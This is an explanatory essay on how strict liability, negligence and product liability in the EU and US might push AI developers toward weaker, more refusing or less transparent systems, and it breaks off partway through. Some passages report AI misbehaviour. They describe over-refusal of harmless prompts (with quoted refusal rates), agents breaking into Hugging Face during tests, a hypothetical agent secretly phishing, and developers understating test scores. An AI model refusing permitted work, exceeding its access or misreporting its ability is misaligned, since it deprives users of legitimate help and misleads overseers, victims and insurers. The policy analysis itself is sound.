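# Does Strict Liability Push AI Developers Toward Less Capable or Less Transparent Systems?

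## What strict liability is and which AI developers face it

Strict liability is a rule of tort law, the branch of law that lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from whoever caused it. It requires a company to pay for harm it causes whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, the main alternative, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts and legislatures have long applied strict liability to blasting, wild animals and, in a weaker form, defective consumer goods. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States are now debating whether to apply it to developers, the companies that train AI models, and to deployers, the companies that use those models in products or services.

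The debate over strict liability is partly about who should bear the losses and partly about how developers would respond. Supporters expect a developer that must pay for every accident to build safer systems, while critics expect it to build less capable ones or to stop looking for dangers that a court might later hold against it. Who is right depends on what the rule requires, and people use "strict liability" for several rules, some close to negligence.

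### One accident under two rules

Suppose a freelance designer tells an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step computer tasks on its own, to free up space on a shared server. The agent misreads the folder permissions and deletes ten years of family photographs belonging to a woman who rents space on the same server. She has never used the agent and has no contract with anyone who made it. The developer had tested the agent by every method then known and taken every known precaution, but still missed the fault.

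If negligence governs the case, the woman must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the deletion, and that the law compensates her kind of loss. She fails on breach. The best-known test of breach comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability P of the accident multiplied by the size L of the loss:

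B < P × L

In practice, a court compares the cost of one more precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Suppose the agent performs 100 million tasks a year, and one task in a million destroys an outsider's data, causing an average loss of $5,000. That makes 100 accidents and $500,000 of harm a year. An automatic check that costs $200,000 a year and halves the accidents prevents $250,000 of harm, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. Having a person approve every deletion would prevent the other 50 accidents, but it would cost $400,000 in users' time to prevent $250,000 of harm, so a reasonable developer would not require it.

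Under negligence, the victims of those 50 accidents get nothing, while under strict liability the developer pays them $250,000 a year, even though preventing their losses would have cost more than the losses. Both rules give the developer a reason to install the automatic check, and neither gives it a reason to add human approval. The extra $250,000 under strict liability makes the agent more expensive to offer, and most predictions about lost capability start from that cost.

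Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove fault but still has to prove causation. The woman must show that she would still have her photographs if the agent had not made the error (cause in fact), and that her loss is the sort of harm that made the error dangerous (legal cause). If she broke her ankle running to the server room, a court would probably not hold the developer liable for that injury. Cause in fact can be hard to sort out with agents, because the designer's vague instruction, the hosting company's loose permissions and the software that a deployer wrapped around the model may each have been necessary for the deletion. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that developer and user both shape what a model does, which complicates any finding of responsibility.

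### Three rules that share a name

American courts impose strict liability on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, the textbook case. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the common law judges often follow, reserves the category for activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not in common usage. Once a court puts an activity in this category, whoever carries it on is liable for the harm that makes it dangerous, however careful they were. A claim over lost photographs would be a poor first case for AI, because losing them puts nobody in physical danger. A court would also have to decide whether AI is in common usage when a few companies develop it but much of the public uses it. Some scholars want to place the most capable models in this category, while Ramakrishnan, in *Tort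 Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main rule.

Most companies encounter strict liability as product liability, which applies only if the product has a defect. A sharp kitchen knife that cuts its owner is not defective, so the manufacturer owes nothing. American law recognises manufacturing, design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. Liability for this kind of defect really is strict, because the maker is liable no matter how much care it took in the factory. Copies of an AI model, however, are identical, so when an agent goes wrong, the complaint is nearly always about the design that all the copies share or about missing warnings.

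To decide whether a design is defective, courts in most American states weigh its risks against its benefits. The plaintiff usually must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. This is Hand's comparison, applied to the product instead of the engineers' conduct. In the example, the agent's design is defective if it lacks the automatic check but not if it lacks human approval, so people harmed by an agent without human approval get no compensation, just as under negligence.

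Strict product liability still differs from negligence in some ways. The plaintiff need not show what anyone at the company knew or neglected. Retailers and distributors can be liable along with the maker. Some states, including California, also let a plaintiff win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the malfunction doctrine, a jury may infer a defect from the failure itself when a product does something that no sound product would do. Ramakrishnan wants courts to apply this doctrine to negligence claims, so that the victim of a badly misbehaving model could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

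The strictest rule makes developers liable for any harm their systems cause, even if the activity isn't classed as dangerous and the product has no defect. The woman would only have to prove that the agent destroyed her photographs, and the developer would have to pay. Such broad rules are rare and limited to particular fields. International conventions impose something like this rule on operators of nuclear plants, and workers' compensation laws impose it on employers for injuries at work. Economists who model strict liability nearly always assume this rule, so their results apply only partly to a law that requires the victim to prove a defect.

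| Rule | What the victim must establish besides causation and loss | Outcome for the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care | She loses |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity belongs in that category | She probably loses |
| US product liability for design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | She loses, unless such a design existed |
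| Liability for any harm caused | Nothing more | She wins |

### The European Union

European law gives a claimant a better chance than American design-defect law does. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian practitioner's guide, explains that this includes both software on the user's machine and cloud services, and that providers of AI systems expressly count as manufacturers. Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the old directive, and the dispute still matters for models already on the market because the old rules continue to govern products released before the changeover. Courts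 will have to decide when a new version of an older model counts as a new product.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the instructions, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to go on learning after release. An agent that erases files belonging to people who never used it seems likely to fall short of the safety the public is entitled to expect. A product, including an AI model, does not become defective merely because its maker later releases a better or safer one. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design but must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, although courts can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume some of these points.

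The covered harms are narrower than the definition of a product. Only natural persons can claim, and only for these losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological damage;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property in exclusively professional use;
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes.

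The directive covers the loss of family photographs, but it would not cover the designer's client files if the agent had erased those. It also excludes financial losses that occur without any of these kinds of damage, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out with a banking example. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the losses themselves, and the directive would not shift such losses to the agent's seller. A company whose systems an agent breaks into has no claim under the directive either, though it may have one under national law. Europe's new strict liability therefore does not apply to many of the accidents that worry businesses most.

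Under the European Union's directive, a developer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, or that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. The maker of a component, which could include a model inside another company's product, is not liable if the fault lay in that product's design or in that company's instructions. Manufacturers can ordinarily also argue that the defect arose after the product left their hands, but this defence is largely unavailable for software that the developer can still update. Failing to supply a security update can itself make the developer liable. The directive also bars developers from using contracts, including terms of service, to limit their liability towards the injured person. It exempts free and open-source software only if the software is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

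For a developer that took every known precaution, the most important defence is the one for undiscoverable defects, often called the development risk defence. The developer must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which is harder than proving reasonable care. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held, on the same defence in the old directive, that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not industry practice. The defence does not cover a weakness that researchers know about but cannot fix, and several of the best-known weaknesses of AI agents are of that kind. A developer might argue that nobody could have found the particular error behind the deletion. The woman would answer that everybody knew agents sometimes exceed their permissions. No court has yet decided how specific the knowledge must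 be to defeat the defence.

Countries may also leave out the defence if their law already did, or remove it for specific categories of product on public interest grounds. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine states that keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, though some of the nine make exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft omits it. A Finnish claimant could therefore win a case that a German claimant would lose against the same developer over the same flaw.

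The directive takes effect through national laws, and many of these are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five, including Spain, with no known progress. Germany has since finished too, when its parliament passed the law on 8 October, as Januschewsky reports, but Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself and must rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects that even in Germany the practical effect will become clear only with the first judgments, because courts must still decide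 which software errors give rise to a claim.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive would have kept liability based on fault, rather than making it strict, and made fault easier to prove, partly through a presumption of causation. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI, is already a full rulebook. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, takes the same view, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir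 that the German centre-right member Axel Voss also sees gaps in the law, so the split does not exactly follow party lines.

One of the gaps concerns testing, because a developer can defend itself under the Product Liability Directive by proving that it had neither marketed the system nor put it into service. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Commission has been looking into incidents in which agents reached external organisations during tests. To close this gap, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

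### The United States

No federal statute sets a general liability rule for AI developers, so the common law of torts applies. Judges develop it case by case, and its default rule is negligence. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks would rather rely on existing liability law than write new safety rules. Eastland also finds few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be. The woman with the lost photographs would face a further obstacle, because American negligence law compensates purely economic and emotional losses sparingly. Ramakrishnan proposes widening the duty of care to cover such losses when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

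Product liability applies only if a court accepts that an AI system is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida let most of her claims go forward. It treated the app as a product where her claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in its conversations. Because the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, it assumed that her factual allegations were true. The ruling therefore did not establish that the app was defective or caused the death, and it does not bind other courts. An agent that deletes files fits the ruling more easily than a chatbot does, since a deletion is hard to describe as an idea or an expression. But even if the agent is a product, the woman must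 still meet the design-defect test, which considers alternative designs and weighs costs. Ramakrishnan also finds product liability a poor fit for open-source release, for private access and for models that a developer uses only internally.

Several pending proposals would change this position, and they vary widely in strictness. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is the strictest. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill classes chatbots as consumer products and requires providers to ensure that using a chatbot does not injure the user. A provider could be liable despite taking all reasonable care. The bill also covers businesses that only distribute chatbots, and it would limit how long providers keep chat logs. As Giella reports it, the duty refers to injury rather than to a defect, which would bring it close to liability for any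 harm caused, though a court might still read in a defect requirement from ordinary product law. The duty protects users, so a stranger whose photographs an agent erased might have no claim under it. Its sponsors introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and a first committee approved it on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention or absence. By mid-November it was before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, and both chambers had yet to vote.

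Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct. Because the bill would excuse a company that made reasonable efforts, its standard resembles negligence.

Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the act would make it easier for third parties, such as the woman in the example, to sue AI developers. A statute can do this without imposing strict liability. For example, it can shift the burden of proof or specify whom the victim may sue, while liability still depends on fault.

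Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill covers only one kind of harm, and its prospects are doubtful. Hawley's call for new rules is at odds with much of his own party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

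A rival Senate draft moves back towards negligence. Its negotiators, including majority leader John Thune, want a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing a September Reuters report). The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, that could nullify a law like New Jersey's before any court had applied it.

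### The responses at issue

A company that releases a model in Europe and the United States in December 2026 is therefore liable for defects in Europe, though enforcement will be uneven at first. In the United States it is liable for negligence, and the reach of product liability claims is uncertain. Neither system makes the company pay for every harm its model causes. But the damages it can expect to pay are rising, and it can try to reduce them in ways that have little to do with safety.

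A developer facing strict liability can make its systems less capable by training a weaker model, blocking some uses or holding a model back. It can test less for dangers and disclose less of what it finds, which leaves plaintiffs with less evidence. It can also keep fewer logs, the stored records of what users asked a system and what the system did. It can leave a jurisdiction that imposes strict liability, or place the risky business in a judgment-proof company, one with too few assets to pay the damages it may cause. It can also buy insurance, which spreads the cost and may come with the insurer's own safety requirements. Negligence liability also gives developers reasons to do several of these things, so only the additional change in their behavior is an effect of strict liability.

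## How much activity strict liability discourages, and when that is too much

In the example of the deleted photographs, strict liability cost the developer an extra $250,000 a year for accidents that were too expensive to prevent. *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1980), explains how such a payment changes behavior. Shavell separated the care level (how many precautions a company takes each time it does an activity) from the activity level (how much of the activity it does). An AI developer's activity level includes how many tasks its agent performs and whether it releases the agent.

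### Care and activity in Shavell's model

Shavell assumes that courts measure care correctly, that companies pay what they owe, that everyone is risk-neutral and that the legal system costs nothing to run. In the version of his model closest to the AI agent case, companies compete, so each sells at cost, and the victims are strangers who can do nothing to avoid an accident.

Let x be the care level and y the number of units sold. Producing one unit with care x costs c(x), and that unit causes expected harm l(x). The customers who buy y units value them at b(y). Society's gain W is the value to customers minus production costs and harm:

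W = b(y) − y·c(x) − y·l(x)

More care raises c and lowers l. The best care level, x*, makes the sum c(x) + l(x) as small as possible. At the best activity level, y*, one more unit is worth exactly what it costs to produce plus the harm it can be expected to cause. Writing b′(y) for the value of one more unit:

b′(y*) = c(x*) + l(x*)

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm, so its cost per unit is c(x) + l(x), and it chooses x* to minimize that cost. Competition sets the price at c(x*) + l(x*). Customers buy until another unit is worth less to them than the price, which happens at y*.

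Under negligence, a company that meets the standard of care owes nothing. If courts set the standard at x*, meeting it costs c(x*) per unit, while falling short costs at least c(x*) + l(x*), because the company then pays for the harm as well. The company therefore takes the same care as under strict liability. But its price is only c(x*), so customers also buy units worth more than their production cost but less than production cost and harm together, which leaves society worse off.

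Spread over the agent's 100 million tasks a year, and treated as amounts that grow with the number of tasks, the figures from the photographs example look like this:

| Precautions | Cost of precautions per task | Expected harm per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 cents | 0.50 cents |
| Automatic check | 0.20 cents | 0.25 cents | 0.45 cents |
| Automatic check and human approval | 0.60 cents | 0 | 0.60 cents |

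The developer installs the automatic check under either rule because it gives the lowest total. Strict liability then adds the remaining quarter of a cent to the price of each task, a rise of 2.5 percent if a task sells for 10 cents. If use falls by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in price, the agent performs about 2.5 million fewer tasks a year and causes one or two fewer accidents. The effect would be much larger for a product whose remaining harm is close to what users will pay for it, and a product whose remaining harm exceeds that amount would disappear.

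Because negligence leaves activity too high, Shavell finds that courts applying it should usually demand more care than x*. The extra precautions cost more than the harm they prevent, but they reduce the activity by making it more expensive. A negligence rule adjusted in this way therefore raises the product's cost, as strict liability does.

The case for strict liability is weaker when the victims are the company's own customers. Under negligence, customers bear the remaining harm themselves, and if they know how large it is, they count it as part of the price and buy the right amount. Negligence fails only if they misjudge the risk. Shavell's model therefore supports New Jersey's chatbot bill, which protects users, to the extent that users underestimate how much a chatbot may harm them. Strangers, such as the woman with the photographs, aren't customers, so they can't respond to the risk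 by buying less. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) similarly argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that dissatisfied users can take their business elsewhere, but outsiders have no such influence over a developer.

Victims can sometimes reduce accident losses too, such as by keeping backups or storing less on shared servers. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm alone can then give both sides the right activity level, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is preferable if the injurer's activity matters more than the victim's, as it probably does when an agent damages the files of someone who has never heard of it.

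Real courts also see only some kinds of care. In Shavell (2018), *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, a construction firm keeps an old crane because it expects nobody could prove in court that it needed a newer one. Negligence gives the firm no reason to replace the crane, while strict liability does if the new crane would reduce harm by more than it costs. An AI developer is in a similar position when deciding how much to spend on inventing better safety methods, since a plaintiff can hardly prove that a method nobody has invented would have worked. Court errors can also make negligence too harsh, because a company that fears being wrongly found careless may take more precautions than are worthwhile.

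### When less activity is a loss

Strict liability is therefore partly meant to reduce activity. Suppose the developer stops its agent from deleting files, which prevents the remaining $250,000 of harm a year. If users value the feature at $100,000 a year more than it costs to run, removing it is an improvement. If they value it at $400,000 more, removing it is defensive design, meaning a change that lowers the developer's expected legal costs but costs society more than the harm it prevents.

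Defensive design does not occur under strict liability in Shavell's model. A developer that can charge users for a feature worth $400,000 will keep it and pay for the $250,000 of harm it causes. To show that strict liability discourages too much activity, and not just some, critics therefore need to explain why a developer would give up something worth more than the harm it causes. Their main explanation is external benefit, meaning benefit to people who pay the developer nothing for it. For instance, an agent that finds security flaws in free software protects everyone who uses the software. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a developer pay all the costs of its activity while it collects only some of the benefits.

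The size of the problem depends on how the external benefit compares with the remaining harm. Let R be the harm per unit that remains after the right precautions, which is l(x*) in Shavell's notation, and let E be the external benefit per unit. The net benefit to society of one more unit is its value to the buyer plus E, minus its production cost and R. Customers will buy the right number of units if the price is the production cost plus R − E. Strict liability adds R to the production cost, which is too much by E, while negligence adds nothing, which is too little by R − E.

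To compare the losses, suppose that the marginal benefit is linear, so that each extra dollar on the price cuts sales by the same number of units, k. A price that is wrong by e dollars then changes sales by k × e units. The units nearest the right quantity matter hardly at all, while the furthest one costs society e dollars, so the average loss is e/2 per unit:

Loss = ½ × k × e²

The loss grows with the square of the error. It is ½kE² under strict liability and ½k(R − E)² under negligence. Strict liability does better when E² is smaller than (R − E)², which simplifies to

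E < R/2

Take a product with remaining harm of $10 per unit, and suppose that each dollar on the price cuts sales by 1,000 units.

| External benefit per unit | Right charge | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $7 | 3,000 units too few; loss of $4,500 | 7,000 units too many; loss of $24,500 |
| $8 | $2 | 8,000 units too few; loss of $32,000 | 2,000 units too many; loss of $2,000 |

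When the external benefit is $5, strict liability and negligence each cause a loss of $12,500. When it is above $10, even negligence leads to too little activity, and the right policy is a subsidy.

E excludes the benefits that paying customers receive, because customers already take them into account when they decide what to buy. An agent that saves its users billions of dollars does not have a large E for that reason alone. Market power, however, affects the comparison much as an external benefit does. Shavell assumes competition, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. A developer with few rivals can charge more than its costs, so its sales are too low even without liability. The point at which strict liability becomes the worse rule is therefore below R/2.

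The law can also charge for only part of the harm. The European directive, for example, requires compensation for lost family photographs but not for lost business files. Suppose liability covers $6 of the $10 in harm. If the external benefit is $3, the charge is $1 too low and the loss is $500, less than under either rule in the table. If the external benefit is $8, the charge is $4 too high and the loss is $8,000, a quarter of the loss under full strict liability. But the directive excludes losses by type, which has no particular connection with how much a use of AI benefits outsiders.

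### Can a court call the release itself careless?

The comparison assumes that developers pay nothing under negligence for harm that occurs despite reasonable care. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether this holds for the decision to release a model. Weil notes that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether the company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil applies the argument to failures that current science can neither predict nor prevent. No reasonable precaution exists against these failures, so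 a court could not name one that the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan answers that a court can call the release itself careless. He considers releasing a model despite a substantial risk of harmful behavior more naturally a failure of care than an excess of activity. Courts have also said that some activities are negligent however carefully people do them. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

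He adds that judges tolerate needless driving because society does, but that society does not accept the claim that an AI system's dangers are unpreventable as an excuse for releasing it. Jurors receive broad instructions about reasonable care that do not mention activity levels. Ramakrishnan has also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

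These replies show that negligence law can cover a release, not that it often will. A drug too harmful for anyone is an extreme case, and a general-purpose model with millions of satisfied users is unlikely to resemble it. The cricket club in *Bolton* won because the risk was small. Developers' arguments so far are also weak evidence, because the suits are recent and some end early. Character.AI and Google, for example, agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases.

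Suppose a model would earn its developer $400 million after the costs of building and running it, but would cause $500 million of harm that no known precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer withholds it. If the model's external benefits are $50 million, withholding it saves society $50 million. If they are $300 million, withholding it costs society $200 million. Under negligence as Weil describes it, the developer releases the model in both cases. Under negligence as Ramakrishnan describes it, a well-informed court would find the developer negligent for releasing the model in the first case but not the second, so the developer would make the right choice in both.

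That result requires the court to estimate the private value, external benefits and harm of a technology with thousands of uses. Shavell notes that under strict liability, apart from questions of causation, a court needs to know only how much harm occurred. Weil similarly argues that liability does not require experts to agree in advance how dangerous a model is, because payments depend on the injuries that actually happen. The developer makes the forecast, and it usually knows most about its own model. But it has no financial reason to include external benefits, which a court could at least consider.

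Even a court that judges releases perfectly decides only whether each release was reasonable. Once it finds that a release was reasonable, the developer pays nothing for the remaining harm from each additional task, so it still has an incentive to engage in too much activity, the problem Shavell identified. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore an answer to Weil on whether courts can stop a bad release, but not on how widely a developer should sell a model whose release was justified.

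### Subsidies and narrower rules

Ramakrishnan worries more about how strict liability affects individual uses. He imagines a user who asks a chatbot about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it may train the chatbot to refuse far more often than is desirable. The developer's interest matches society's if it must pay only when giving the answer was unjustified, at least when courts judge accurately.

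Most of the benefit in this example goes to the user. Many users pay nothing or a flat monthly fee, so one more helpful answer brings the developer no extra revenue, while one more risky answer adds to its expected liability. For these users, the benefit of the answer is external to the developer in practice, even if they subscribe. Competition reduces the problem, because users can leave a chatbot that refuses too much, but a developer may lose few subscribers over any one kind of question.

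In a 2024 article for Lawfare, a legal affairs site, Weil proposed using grants, tax credits and prizes to subsidize the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders. Shavell recommends the same combination of strict liability and subsidies for risky activities in general. The developer pays R in liability and receives E in subsidies, so the net charge is R − E, which is exactly the right amount.

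Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not have this effect, because a developer with a large annual grant still saves money by refusing the question about doses. The subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and he doubts that a legislature will create such a scheme soon or that officials could run it well. This is a strong objection to relying on subsidies, but it also casts doubt on his own solution. A court that weighs external benefits needs much of the same information, although it only has to decide whether a choice was reasonable, not put an exact price on it.

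Weil also thinks that people exaggerate the danger to innovation. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, he argues, developers will have strong reason to invest even after paying for the harm it causes, just as power companies can be made to pay for pollution and still sell electricity. This is a good reason to expect AI development to continue, but less reason to expect developers to avoid defensive design, because a very profitable developer can still drop a use that earns little and carries some legal risk.

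A narrower form of strict liability avoids many of these problems. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, a 2025 proposal under which the victim must prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it. The victim must also prove that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the victim proves both, the model's developer pays, however careful it was. In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals identities.

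This rule would not cover much of what worries Ramakrishnan. His examples include a model that teaches programming so well that a novice uses the skills to rob a crypto wallet, and a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. A human tutor or a competent doctor would ordinarily commit no tort by doing the same, so the developer would not be liable. The two scholars are fairly close on clear malfunctions, since Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. They still differ over a developer that can prove it took reasonable care, which would be liable under Weil's rule but could avoid liability under Ramakrishnan's.

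Another way to narrow the rule is to limit it to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The R/2 test supports strict liability for a capability with great remaining harm and little external benefit, and the ability to design new pathogens could be one. Hacking ability is harder to classify. Ramakrishnan sees no clear line between a model that can attack power grids on its own and one that finds weaknesses in complicated code, and he thinks openly releasing the second kind may sometimes help defenders more than attackers.

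American courts exclude activities in common usage from strict liability, and this exclusion would become a further obstacle as dangerous capabilities spread. Shavell considers the exclusion a mistake because when many people carry on a dangerous activity, the total harm is larger and the case for strict liability is stronger. He looked at the law of a wide range of other countries and found the exclusion in none of them.

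### What liability does to safety spending

Shavell's model treats care as a cost of each unit, so a fall in sales does not change how careful a company is. But an AI developer pays for a model's safety training once, and every later task benefits. If liability reduces the number of tasks, it also reduces the developer's gain from safety training.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this effect. One developer supplies a model to several competing deployers, who pay it access fees. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety training. The deployers negotiate their fees, may add training of their own, and then compete for customers. In the basic version, only the deployers bear the cost of accidents. The developer still invests in safety because deployers will pay more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it receives only part of what its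 investment is worth to them.

An appendix makes the developer liable as well. Safety spending then moves in the same direction as this product:

(1 − a − aₚ − w) × (b + bₚ)

Prices are in units where 1 is the most any customer would pay. Running the model costs w. Accident costs that training can reduce are b for the deployers and bₚ for the developer. The developer's liability for accidents that remain even after perfect training is aₚ, and a is the deployers' liability for those accidents plus their production costs. New liability lowers the first bracket, because the product becomes less profitable and sells less, and raises the second, because training now saves the developer money.

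Suppose that before the change the first bracket is 0.5 and the second is 0.02, so their product is 0.01. If the law adds 0.01 of reducible liability and 0.05 of unavoidable liability, the product rises by 35 percent to 0.0135, and safety spending goes up. If it adds 0.002 of reducible liability and 0.1 of unavoidable liability, the product falls by 12 percent to 0.0088, and safety spending goes down. Under an accurate negligence rule, a developer that met the standard of care would not owe the unavoidable part, so this kind of drop in safety spending would occur mainly under strict liability. It is most likely for the failures that Weil emphasizes, which nobody yet knows how to prevent.

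The result is theoretical, and it depends on assumptions that matter for AI. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, for which Weil would add punitive damages because no developer could pay for the full harm. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, which excludes chatbots that become safer by refusing to answer.

The same appendix considers a law that only moves some existing liability from deployers to the developer. Safety spending and everyone's profits then stay the same, because the developer recovers the cost through higher access fees. If this holds in practice, a legislature that wants more safety spending gains little by shifting liability between the two companies, so long as both can pay and can negotiate over the fee. A developer that gives away open weights, model files anyone can download and run, can't recover the cost this way because it charges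 no access fee.

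## Four ways a developer can offer less capability

Critics who say that strict liability makes AI "less capable" treat four different decisions as one, though these decisions avoid different liabilities and hurt different people. Suppose a developer knows how to build a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Companies would use it to repair their systems, and some criminals would use it to break into other people's. A developer that fears having to pay damages could train a weaker model instead. It could also build the strong model but keep it for its own staff, release it but have it refuse most security work, or release it and report a lower test score than it can achieve.

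| What the developer does | Liability it avoids | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a weaker model | Claims over harm that only the stronger model could have done | Users, and outsiders who would have benefited |
| Releases a strong model that refuses more tasks or users | Claims arising from the blocked uses | People with harmless requests |
| Keeps the strong model for internal use | Most product liability, but not negligence | Would-be customers; outsiders still face accidents |
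| Understates the model's ability in tests | Only duties, premiums and evidence that depend on the score | Victims, insurers and users who trust the score |

### Training a weaker model

The surest way for a developer to avoid liability for a strong model is never to train it. A model that doesn't exist can't harm customers, escape from a test or be stolen, so no liability rule can make the developer pay for it. But the developer also gives up the model's potential earnings, and the public loses its external benefits.

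A weaker model can also cause more accidents, though. The agent in the photographs example deleted the wrong files because it misread the folder permissions, and a more capable agent would make that mistake less often. Even with the automatic check, accidents cost outsiders $250,000 a year. If a better model halved the accidents, a developer under strict liability would save $125,000 a year, while a developer that already met the negligence standard would save nothing. Strict liability therefore encourages developers to offer more capability when the harm comes from incompetence, but less when it comes from things that only a competent model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

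Developers do consider training less, but the known reasons have little to do with damages. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people inside and outside the two companies have debated whether to train new models at all. Anthropic also said it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first stage of training, so it could improve security.

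### Refusing more tasks

A developer that blocks only the risky uses keeps most of its sales. But it can't see which requests will lead to harm, so it must choose how much risk to accept. Suppose a user asks whether a piece of code has a flaw an attacker could exploit. The answer is worth 50 cents to the user, but the user pays a flat monthly fee, so answering earns the developer only about 5 cents in goodwill. If someone misuses the answer, the average loss is $10,000.

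Society gains from the answer as long as the chance of misuse is below 1 in 20,000, because the expected harm is then less than 50 cents. A developer that must pay for every misuse loses money once the chance exceeds 1 in 200,000. It will refuse requests whose chance of misuse falls between those two figures, which is defensive design on a small scale. Under an accurate negligence rule, the developer would owe nothing for answering them.

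Researchers call it over-refusal when a model turns down a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a model that won't explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. How common this is depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on harmless prompts in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of prompts on XSTest, an older set of innocent questions with alarming words in them, and between 15.2 and 45.2 percent on FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

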